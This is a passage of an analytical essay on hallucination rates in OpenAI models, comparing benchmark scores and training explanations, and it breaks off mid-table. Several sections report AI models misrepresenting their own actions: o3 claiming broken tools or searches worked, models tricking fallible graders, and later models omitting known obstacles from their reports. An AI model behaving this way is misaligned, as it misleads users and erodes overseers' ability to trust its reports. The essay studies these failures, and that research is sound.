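GPT-4.1 and o3 attempted the same share of the questions, but o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 12 points lower. With 1,000 questions, each gap is more than five standard errors. If o3 was built on GPT-4.1, then its reasoning training, including the extra thinking it does before answering, came with fewer false answers on this test. If o3 was built directly on GPT-4o, the improvement is larger, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o because, where several questions were similar, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep ones that GPT-4o and two other models had all answered wrongly.

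This result also counts against a reader's suggestion, in a comment on AI Futures Project's post, that o3 did badly on PersonQA either because it is a smaller model or because heavy reinforcement learning corrupts stored knowledge. If o3 had lost much of its base model's knowledge, it should not have beaten GPT-4.1 by 12 points while attempting the same share of the questions. Its accuracy also doesn't suggest that it knows less than o1.

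The base doesn't seem to explain why o3 declines so rarely on SimpleQA either. The chat versions of both candidate bases answer at least 97% of the questions in Haas and colleagues' test. In OpenAI's tests, o1 left 9% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and GPT-4o only 1%, so something in o1's post-training probably made it more cautious. o3 left almost nothing unanswered, which suggests its post-training didn't have the same effect. But the difference is only a few points, and models may decline PersonQA questions for other reasons.

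There is no equally good comparison for o4-mini, because Haas and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's SimpleQA accuracy is 16.8%, so it answered at most 83.2% of the questions wrongly, compared with 79% for o4-mini in the April card. If GPT-4.1 mini declined to answer more than about 4% of the questions, it hallucinated less than o4-mini. Otherwise, it hallucinated more.

### If o3 rests on GPT-4o's pretraining

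If SemiAnalysis's account is right, GPT-4o is the natural baseline for both o1 and o3. On PersonQA, 36% of the answers o3 gave were wrong, compared with 38% for GPT-4o in December. These scores come from different system cards, so the small difference means little. But they suggest that o3 was about as reliable as GPT-4o and that o1 was the unusual model, more cautious than the other two.

o3 appears to hallucinate much more than GPT-4o in longer answers. In OpenAI's chart comparing models without web access, o3's hallucination rates on two tests of long factual answers appear to be 5.9% and 7.9%, compared with 0.9% and 1.1% for GPT-4o. Its rate on biographies is about four times GPT-4o's. If these readings are correct and the two models share their pretraining, then something OpenAI did afterward made o3 much less reliable in long answers. That could include mid-training as well as reinforcement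 learning.

GPT-5 offers another comparison if, as Kourabi and Patel state, it has the same base as o3. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, includes one that measures what models can recall. On that test, o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only about 2%, judging from its scores. That leaves wrong answers on about 41% of all questions for o3 and 31% for GPT-5. Post-training would then have reduced wrong answers by about 10 points and correct answers by about 1 point.

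The nearly equal accuracy is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't prove it, since two different bases of similar size could score about the same. AI Futures Project had expected GPT-5 to be built on GPT-4.5 or a new base of similar size. That would be hard to reconcile with these scores, because GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

### What a larger base did for GPT-4.5

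GPT-4.5 is OpenAI's clearest example of how more pretraining affects hallucination. In the February 2025 card, OpenAI calls the model its largest and most knowledgeable yet and says that scaling up this kind of training reduces hallucination rates. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of PersonQA questions correctly and 19% incorrectly, leaving 3% unanswered. The right comparison is with GPT-4o's December scores of 50% correct and 30% incorrect, because the first version of the GPT-4.5 card gives the wrong figures for GPT-4o.

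In the same card, o1 had nearly the same hallucination rate (20%) but left a quarter of the questions unanswered. More pretraining doesn't seem to have made GPT-4.5 decline that often. Of the PersonQA questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 86% wrongly instead of declining, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for o3. If GPT-4.5 had guessed this often with only GPT-4o's accuracy, its hallucination rate would have been about 43%.

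The non-answer share fell from 20% for GPT-4o to 3% for GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model and didn't have the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for the o-series. A similar fall from o1 to o3 therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI changed how it trains models to reason, because a base model with more knowledge of people could have the same effect.

Besides changing GPT-4.5's pretraining, OpenAI added new training techniques that use data from smaller models. It combined these with methods similar to GPT-4o's, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The new techniques could account for some of the change in how readily GPT-4.5 answers.

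### Filtering out personal information

OpenAI also removes some information about people before training, which could affect PersonQA more than a general test of facts. In its December 2024 card, OpenAI says it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information in the training data for o1 and o1-mini. It describes similar filtering for GPT-4.5. It doesn't publish the rules or say how much text the filters remove.

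A filter meant for home addresses and phone numbers might also remove pages with the kind of public facts that PersonQA covers. If OpenAI changed the filter between two base models, the newer model's knowledge of people could grow or shrink while its general knowledge stayed about the same. A partial filter might be especially harmful if it left enough text for a model to recognize a name but too little to learn the details.

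There is no evidence in the scores that stricter filtering hurt o3. Losing facts about people should have lowered its PersonQA accuracy, but o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 did in either system card. GPT-4.5's 78% accuracy also shows that a model can learn most of the facts in PersonQA despite the filtering. A looser filter could explain o3's higher accuracy and greater readiness to answer, but so could newer training text or a change in post-training. OpenAI could separate these explanations by testing the base models on PersonQA before post-training and comparing how often each gives the correct answer a high probability.

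## o3 and o4-mini with and without web search

OpenAI's April 2025 launch post presents o3 and o4-mini as its first reasoning models that can use every tool in ChatGPT, including web search. Search could distort the comparison with o1 if OpenAI tested some models with it and others without it. Testing them all without search could also distort the comparison, by putting models trained to look things up at a disadvantage.

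### Was search on in April?

OpenAI tested o3 for hallucination without search. The April card mentions browsing in several tests of dangerous capabilities, but not in the hallucination tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three months later, covers a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. It states that the o3 scores in the April card "reflected performance without browsing" and gives new scores for o3 with browsing.

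| o3 | Correct | Incorrect | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA without search (April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA with search (July 2025) | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| SimpleQA without search (April 2025) | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA with search (July 2025) | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |

The statement doesn't mention o4-mini or o1, but their scores leave little doubt that they ran without search. o4-mini answered 20% of SimpleQA correctly in April, close to the 23% to 24% it got in August, when OpenAI says search was off. o1 answered 47% correctly, about half of o3's score with search. Giving search to o3 alone also wouldn't explain its higher hallucination rate, since search would have made it look better than o1.

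The same reasoning helps with the other cards.

| System card | Search during the hallucination tests |
|---|---|
| o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 (December 2024 to February 2025) | Probably off, since no model got more than 78% of PersonQA right |
| Deep research (February 2025) | On for deep research, probably off for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Off |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | On for ChatGPT agent and o3 |
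| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Off |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Off for SimpleQA, tested both ways for long answers |

The deep research system card seems to be the only one that puts results with and without web search in the same table. OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 13% for deep research, compared with 20% for o1, and concluded that the new model hallucinates less. But deep research could look up the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two models' training differs.

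OpenAI blamed part of that 13% on out-of-date reference answers. By July, o3 with search agreed with the answer key on 96.6% of the questions, so the key can have contained few outdated answers by then. If the key was about as accurate in April, its errors explain very little of o3's 33%.

### Could training with search hurt a model without it?

OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools and to decide when to use them. This training might have taught them habits that work well with search and badly without it.

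At its strongest, this argument doesn't need a reward that favors guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of remembering a fact correctly, and a search fixes its mistake 90% of the time when it remembers wrongly. Its chance of ending up with the right answer is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

Even if a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, the model should answer when it has search, because its 92% chance of being right is above the 90% needed to break even. Without search, that chance falls to 20%, and if the model keeps answering as it did in training, it loses 7 points per question on average. Training that punished wrong answers severely could therefore still produce a model that guesses too often without search.

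The model could also learn to start from a guess, since a wrong guess only means another search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) finds this pattern in search agents built on other companies' models, where more than half of the queries started from something the model had generated rather than retrieved.

This would fit the PersonQA scores well, since o3 left far fewer questions unanswered than o1 did. It would also be an effect of the reinforcement learning recipe, which includes the choice of training tasks. But the effect would be narrower than many readers assumed in April, because the extra false answers would appear mainly when search was off.

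There is indirect evidence for parts of the argument:

- A model can come to rely on search for everything. *AdaSearch* (2025) tested Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with search and rewarded for correct final answers. It searched on every query, even when it could have answered from memory. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to search, so o3 may depend on it less.
- The usual reward can leave avoidable errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that search training rewards right answers but doesn't penalize invented ones when a search fails. They added a reward for declining, adjusted to how well the model could already handle each question. Precision rose by up to 10.3 points, with only a small loss of accuracy.
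- A model trained on tools may imagine having them. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason and then use tools. When they gave it a request that needed a tool but offered none, the share of responses in which it made one up rose from 34.8% to 90.2%.

The last result comes closest to the situation on PersonQA, but it doesn't test memory. Yin and colleagues asked for things like the current time in a particular village, which no model can know without a tool. Their other experiments also suggest that tool training isn't the main cause. When they trained the model to call tools without reasoning first, the rate reached only 41.4%. Training on math problems without tools raised the rate too.

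Other evidence points against the argument. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that rewards individual segments of a response. Without tools, models trained this way did about as well as the original models. On the math test GSM8K, one went from 91.6% to 91.4% and another from 85.3% to 85.6%. But these scores don't measure whether a model admits when it can't solve a problem.

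The gpt-oss models are another reason for doubt. OpenAI post-trained them much as it did o3, and it trained them to work with or without tools, depending on the system prompt. If it did the same for o3, then o3 had practiced answering without search.

A direct test would ask PersonQA questions offline to two copies of a model that differ only in whether they had search during training. Both copies would need the same list of available tools, because the list alone can change how a model answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models correctly answered 98.2% of a set of easy questions that needed no tool, but the Llama model's answer rate fell to 38% when an unnecessary tool was available. OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of o3 trained without tools, so the effect of the mismatch on o3's score is unknown.

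### The broken-tools test

The closest test of this question for o3 is in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI gave models tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. By that definition, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

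Testing a model with a broken search tool is different from testing it without one. In the broken-tools test, browsing appears to be available and the task calls for it, so the model may falsely claim that its search worked. In an offline test of facts, there is no search to lie about. The tests also score different errors. If o3 correctly remembers a politician's birthplace but claims to have found it on a website, the response counts as deceptive but not as a hallucination. An honest mistake about the birthplace counts as a hallucination but not as deception.

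A failed search can also leave a model worse off than no search. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models found the right answer in at least one of four attempts on an average of 26.1% of the questions without search, but only 6.2% with the altered index. All six did worse, and one fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Some of the drop must come from the misleading documents, which a search that returned only an error code wouldn't supply.

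*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses a cleaner design that keeps the prompt the same and varies only whether the tool's output is usable. OpenAI could run o3 on PersonQA this way, adding a third condition with no tool, to measure how much of the problem comes from the tool failure itself.

Another result in the GPT-5 card suggests that o3 tended to carry on without something it needed, even when the missing thing wasn't a tool. When OpenAI asked about charts but left out the images, 87% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure in tasks of this kind, so the result shows that training can reduce the tendency, but it doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI doesn't report these tests for o1, so they can't show whether the tendency was new in o3.

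### Long answers with search on and off

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on long answers with and without web search, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact prompts request detailed responses about broad concepts (LongFact-Concepts) or specific things such as people and places (LongFact-Objects), and FActScore prompts request biographies.

OpenAI used o3 itself to grade the responses in two steps. First, o3 listed the relevant factual claims in a response, counting repeated claims only once. OpenAI's example turns a two-sentence description of Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he belongs to the Democratic Party. Then o3 checked the claims in batches of ten, with up to three web searches for each, and marked them true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong.

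The rates below come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | o3 without search | o3 with search | o4-mini without search | o4-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| LongFact-Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% |
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 37.7% | 5.1% |

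Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which quotes an article in Nature, gives the same two figures for o3 on LongFact-Objects.

Search helps most with biographies, where it cuts o3's error rate by about three quarters and o4-mini's by almost seven eighths. Without search, o4-mini makes many more errors about people than o3 does, but with search it makes slightly fewer. One would expect this if the smaller model's main problem were missing knowledge, as OpenAI suggested in April.

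Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors that remain with search. With search, o3 got about 5% of its claims wrong on each test, while gpt-5-thinking got at most 1% wrong. Even without search, GPT-4o had lower error rates on LongFact (0.9% and 1.1%) than o3 did with search.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) shows an equally clear gap between reasoning models and chat models, in results reported without search and with the reasoning models set to high effort.

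| Test, without search | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| FActScore | 6.7% | 23.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% |

On biographies, each reasoning model's error rate is about 3.5 times that of the chat model it may be built on. The result is reversed on Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, where o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that a short question asks both models about the same fact, while in a biography each model chooses what to include. o3 may include uncertain details that GPT-4.1 would leave out. Readers could check this if OpenAI published how many claims each model made and how specific they were.

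One weakness of these tests is that o3 grades its own answers. It may miss the same errors when checking a biography that it made when writing it, and web search only partly prevents this. But missing its own errors would make o3 look better than it is, so this can't explain why o3 does worse than the chat models. The grader doesn't seem to raise many false alarms, since with search on it marked less than 1% of gpt-5-thinking's LongFact claims as wrong. It could still be stricter on some kinds of claims than on others. OpenAI's comparison with human reviewers covered a different grader, the one used for its ChatGPT-style prompts.

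### Errors per claim and errors per question

It is tempting to set o3's 24% on FActScore beside its 33% on PersonQA, since both tests are about people and neither allowed search. But the first is a share of claims and the second a share of questions. If a response contains n claims and each has the same independent chance r of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With search, o3's error rate on biographies is 5.7%. If errors were independent, a biography with 20 claims would have a 69% chance of containing at least one. Errors tend to cluster in biographies of obscure people, so the true share of such biographies with an error is probably lower, but it would still be far above 5.7%.

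A model can also lower its rate per claim by adding easy, true claims, without removing any errors. If 4 of the 20 claims in a biography are false, the rate is 20%. Adding 20 true claims about basic facts, such as the person's nationality and profession, halves it to 10%. A model can't do this on PersonQA, because OpenAI chooses which fact the model has to supply.

The two kinds of test also score caution differently. Declining to answer a PersonQA question lowers a model's accuracy. The long-answer tests have no accuracy score and don't count omitted details. When search is off, OpenAI tells the grader to ignore statements such as "I'm not finding [topic]". A short, careful biography can therefore get a perfect score even if it contains almost no information.

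### What each setting measures

Without search, a score depends on what information the model has stored and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. Comparisons of how OpenAI trained o1 and o3 should use this setting. It also matters in practice because many developers use OpenAI's models through its API without web search.

The score with search is closer to what people get from ChatGPT, where browsing is on by default. When someone there asks o3 about a public figure, 2.4% is a better guide than 33%, provided that o3 runs a search and the search works. Real questions are also less tidy than PersonQA's. In OpenAI's test on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3, so o3 could still improve a lot even with search.

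Scores with search also depend on things other than the model. OpenAI warns in the April launch post that its browsing results may not be reproducible through the API, which uses a different search engine. SimpleQA's answers are public, so a model with search could find them online. On other tests, OpenAI blocked some websites and monitored for copied answers, but it doesn't mention such precautions when giving o3's SimpleQA score with search. Flaws in the answer key also matter when scores are near the top of the scale. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, below o3's 95.4%, and OpenAI found that the agent's more thorough research had sometimes turned up problems with the grading rubric, such as possible mistakes in Wikipedia.

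OpenAI hasn't published a PersonQA score for o1 with search, so the doubling in hallucination rate from o1 to o3 has been shown only without search. The gap may be much smaller, or absent, when both models can look up the answer.

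## o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini and published SimpleQA scores for both without web search. The two reasoning models have nearly the same stored knowledge. OpenAI also published scores for o3, its successor gpt-5-thinking, and the very small gpt-5-thinking-nano.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Error among answers | Share of misses answered wrongly |
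|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |

The accuracy of the two mini models differs by 2 points, or about two standard errors. Their hallucination rates differ by 49 points.

Most of that drop comes from answering fewer questions. If o4-mini had left 52% of the questions unanswered at random, it would have answered about 12% correctly and 36% incorrectly. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. So answering fewer questions accounts for about 39 points of the drop, and better selection of which questions to answer accounts for the other 10.

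gpt-5-thinking-mini might know more than its accuracy suggests, since it declined so many questions. The forced-guessing experiment by Kalai and colleagues makes a large hidden advantage unlikely. When they told GPT-5-mini (the version of this model that OpenAI offers to developers) to guess, it scored almost exactly as o4-mini did. Only about 9% of the answers it added under that instruction were correct, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. Their setup wasn't identical to OpenAI's, though, since the model declined more questions by default.

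The newer model's caution lost it few correct answers. o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a correct one. For o3 and o1 on PersonQA, the break-even penalty was 71% with the April scores. gpt-5-thinking-mini still scores slightly below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a correct one, because more than half of the answers it gives are wrong.

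### Size and reinforcement learning don't fix the rate

OpenAI trained both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini to reason through reinforcement learning, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini has about a third of o4-mini's hallucination rate without more factual knowledge. Models without this training can also answer almost every question. GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, left only 1% of SimpleQA questions unanswered in December 2024 and got 90% wrong.

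gpt-5-thinking-nano is an even clearer case against blaming limited knowledge. It answered only 11% of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was lower than that of o3 or gpt-5-thinking. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as o4-mini, so nearly all of its advantage over o4-mini came from declining. In the four pairs of larger and smaller models from OpenAI's other cards, the smaller model always had the higher hallucination rate. Among the three GPT-5 reasoning models, the largest has the highest.

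The comparison shows that training a small model to reason doesn't have to result in a high hallucination rate. The training recipe behind o3 and o4-mini could still have encouraged guessing, and OpenAI could have corrected the problem in the next recipe.

The change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was much smaller. The newer model's hallucination rate was 6 points lower, too large a difference to be chance, but it still gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 89% of the questions it didn't get right. In its September 2025 post, OpenAI suggests why abstaining might be easier for small models. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in the language, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. gpt-5-thinking may often have to make that judgment on SimpleQA. But OpenAI may also have trained the two sizes differently, and the scores can't distinguish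 between these explanations.

On FActScore biographies, which test longer answers, OpenAI's chart of results without search appears to show an error rate of 3.7% for both gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, down from 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini. The mini model matches the larger one despite having far less factual knowledge, probably because it leaves out details when its confidence is low.

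### What OpenAI changed in training

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that reducing factual hallucinations was one focus of training. It trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on stored knowledge. It focused especially on complex, open-ended questions, which fits the fact that gpt-5-thinking improved more on biographies than on SimpleQA.

OpenAI doesn't describe the rewards it used for factual questions. It does say that it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. These included tasks with broken tools or missing images, and coding tasks that needed hardware or network access the model didn't have.

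On coding tasks of this kind, deceptive responses fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that are underspecified or have no answer. There, gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3. Training a model to admit that a tool is broken may carry over only partly to questions that can't be answered for other reasons.

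OpenAI also acknowledges in this card that reinforcement learning can cause the problem the company was trying to fix, because models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders when successful attempts earn a high reward. But this is a general statement about deception, and OpenAI doesn't use it to explain o3's PersonQA score.

It is unclear which of these changes made gpt-5-thinking-mini decline so often. OpenAI describes the rewards for admitting failure only for gpt-5-thinking, which declined just 5% of SimpleQA questions. It also doesn't disclose the size or base model of either mini model. A new base could have made gpt-5-thinking-mini better at predicting whether its answers were correct, although similar accuracy under forced guessing suggests that the base didn't add much knowledge. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one base model, with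 and without the new rewards, and give both the same prompt.

Later models didn't improve steadily at admitting failure. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which the model obeyed instead of abstaining. A test's answer format can therefore change how often a model declines to answer, even without an instruction to guess.

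In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that needed an unavailable search tool. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

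### How OpenAI replaced its factuality tests

OpenAI appears to have last published PersonQA scores in the gpt-oss card of August 5, 2025. The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card, published two days later, includes SimpleQA but not PersonQA. OpenAI kept reporting SimpleQA until October. It doesn't explain in the hallucination sections of its later cards why it dropped either test.

- October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has what appear to be the last SimpleQA scores in the cards, for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model.
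- November 12, 2025. OpenAI included no factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).
- December 11, 2025. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and counted both false claims and responses with a major error. It found GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better.
- Early 2026. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI used two internal tests, one of them covering fields such as medicine, law and finance. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* gives that figure as the largest reduction.
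- March 5, 2026. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't include one for hallucination.
- April 23, 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI kept using the test of flagged conversations for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It used the test again in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. From GPT-5.6 on, the test separately measures whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged.

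The new tests are closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA's trivia, but outsiders can check even less about them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI gives "barely any details" about its hallucination test for Astra, not even the number of items. OpenAI says Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low effort settings, but gives the figures only in a chart.

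### Why the new scores don't continue the old series

Testing on an older model's past mistakes favors newer models. Suppose two models each make an error in 10% of conversations, and their errors are unrelated. If OpenAI tests both on conversations in which the older model made an error, the newer model will make an error in about 10% of them. The older model will do worse if it tends to repeat its mistakes. If it repeats half of them, its error rate on the test will be about five times the newer model's, even though the two are equally reliable overall.

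The size of this effect in OpenAI's results is unknown, because OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations come from users of "prior models". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results look somewhat like the example, in that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors much less often. The newer model may have partly replaced old mistakes with different ones.

Comparisons also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that responses contained an error only 3% less often, which it explains by GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if the error rate per claim fell from 10% to 7.7% while the number of claims per response rose from 10 to about 12.5, the share of responses containing an error would fall by about 3%,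 assuming errors were independent. OpenAI had made a similar remark about o3 a year earlier, but o3's additional claims on PersonQA came at least partly from answering more questions, while GPT-5.5's come from longer or denser responses.

Scores can also shift when the test keeps roughly the same description. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the August 2025 card, gives these results for ChatGPT-style prompts:

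| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

With search on, o3 was about as reliable as GPT-4o on these prompts. gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors and gave only slightly fewer correct claims, so saying less was not the main reason for the drop in errors.

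By December, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate had fallen by about three quarters to 1.1% of claims, but had risen by half to 7.3% of responses, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a secondary source for the charts in the GPT-5.2 card. A different model version could explain some of this, but a change in the prompts or the grader seems more likely because the two measures moved in opposite directions.

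Two reports on that December card rank the models differently. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), a blog post, cites Mashable for average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking is worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures. The rankings probably differ because the blog post's figures come from tests without search and Aigazine's from tests with it. A reader who combined figures from the two reports could find either a rise or a fall in hallucination rate between the same two models.

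Changing the test can also change how size seems to affect hallucination. OpenAI found that larger GPT-5.6 models tended to do better than smaller ones on the flagged conversations, while among the GPT-5 reasoning models, the smaller ones did better on SimpleQA. A small model can avoid a trivia error by declining to answer, but in a conversation that calls for a long answer, it may have to cover a subject it has learned poorly.

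### Can anyone still compare o1 and o3 with current models?

SimpleQA allows only a loose comparison between o1 and GPT-5. OpenAI's system cards reported hallucination rates of 44% for o1 in April 2025 and 40% for gpt-5-thinking in August. But o3's rate fell from 51% to 46% between the same two cards, so a 4-point difference is weak evidence that gpt-5-thinking is more reliable than o1. We can compare o3 and gpt-5-thinking more safely because both scores come from the August card.

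From GPT-5 onward, AA-Omniscience is more useful than OpenAI's cards, because Artificial Analysis gave successive models the same kind of questions. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski, up from 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 49% to 37% of all questions, even though GPT-5.5 was slightly less likely to decline to answer when it didn't know.

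Those scores can't be combined with OpenAI's SimpleQA results into a single trend from o1 to GPT-5.5, because the questions and prompts differ. Scores from before and after the benchmark's October 2026 revision aren't on the same scale either.

The flagged-conversation results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mainly compare each model with its recent predecessors and don't go back as far as o1 or o3. To restore a comparison with those older models, OpenAI could run SimpleQA on its current models without search and publish the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. The results would need to be read with some caution, because newer models have had more chances to train on the published questions.

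## Reinforcement learning on open-weight base models

Researchers outside OpenAI can test how reinforcement learning affects hallucination in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. These experiments can hold the base model fixed and change only the training, which no comparison of OpenAI's released models can do. Outsiders can't run the equivalent experiment on OpenAI's models, such as retraining o1 with o3's reinforcement learning recipe to see whether it would hallucinate more.

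### The case for blaming the recipe

Two days after OpenAI released o3, TechCrunch (2025) quoted Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee then at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce. He hypothesized that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series "may amplify issues that are usually mitigated (but not fully erased)" by standard post-training.

In a fuller version of the argument, ordinary post-training teaches a model to admit ignorance some of the time. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then uses only problems with checkable answers, mostly in math and programming. Declining to answer never earns a reward, so the model should admit ignorance less often as training continues.

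The published scores fit this account. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 declined to answer far fewer PersonQA questions. Hallucination rates fell with GPT-5, after OpenAI began rewarding models for admitting failure.

If the account is right, training an open-weight model on ordinary reasoning problems should make it decline less often. Rewarding it for declining should reverse the change.

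### Training on problems that always have an answer

The first prediction holds in an experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. The models earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

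Shi and colleagues then tested the models on unanswerable questions. One problem gives the average of a list of consecutive numbers after one has been erased, but not the number the list starts with. All four models declined such questions less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

The change extended beyond math. On SelfAware, a set of 1,032 factual questions that have no answer (such as where all aliens are located), the trained models declined to answer between 1% and 16% of the time.

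This is the most direct evidence for the recipe explanation, because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. But the experiment used questions that have no answer, while PersonQA questions have answers that the model may not have learned. A model can spot a missing condition in a math problem by reading carefully, but it has to assess its own memory to decline a PersonQA question for the right reason. The four models also declined few unanswerable questions before training, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning would affect a model as cautious as o1.

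### Distillation removes most non-answers

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on answerable questions and examined the training stages separately. They compared each of two Qwen chat models with a distilled model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on examples written by its reasoning model R1. They also tested versions of the distilled models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model on coding and the 32-billion-parameter model on math.

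The table counts non-answers on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another test of factual questions, taken together.

| Models | Non-answers on both tests | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
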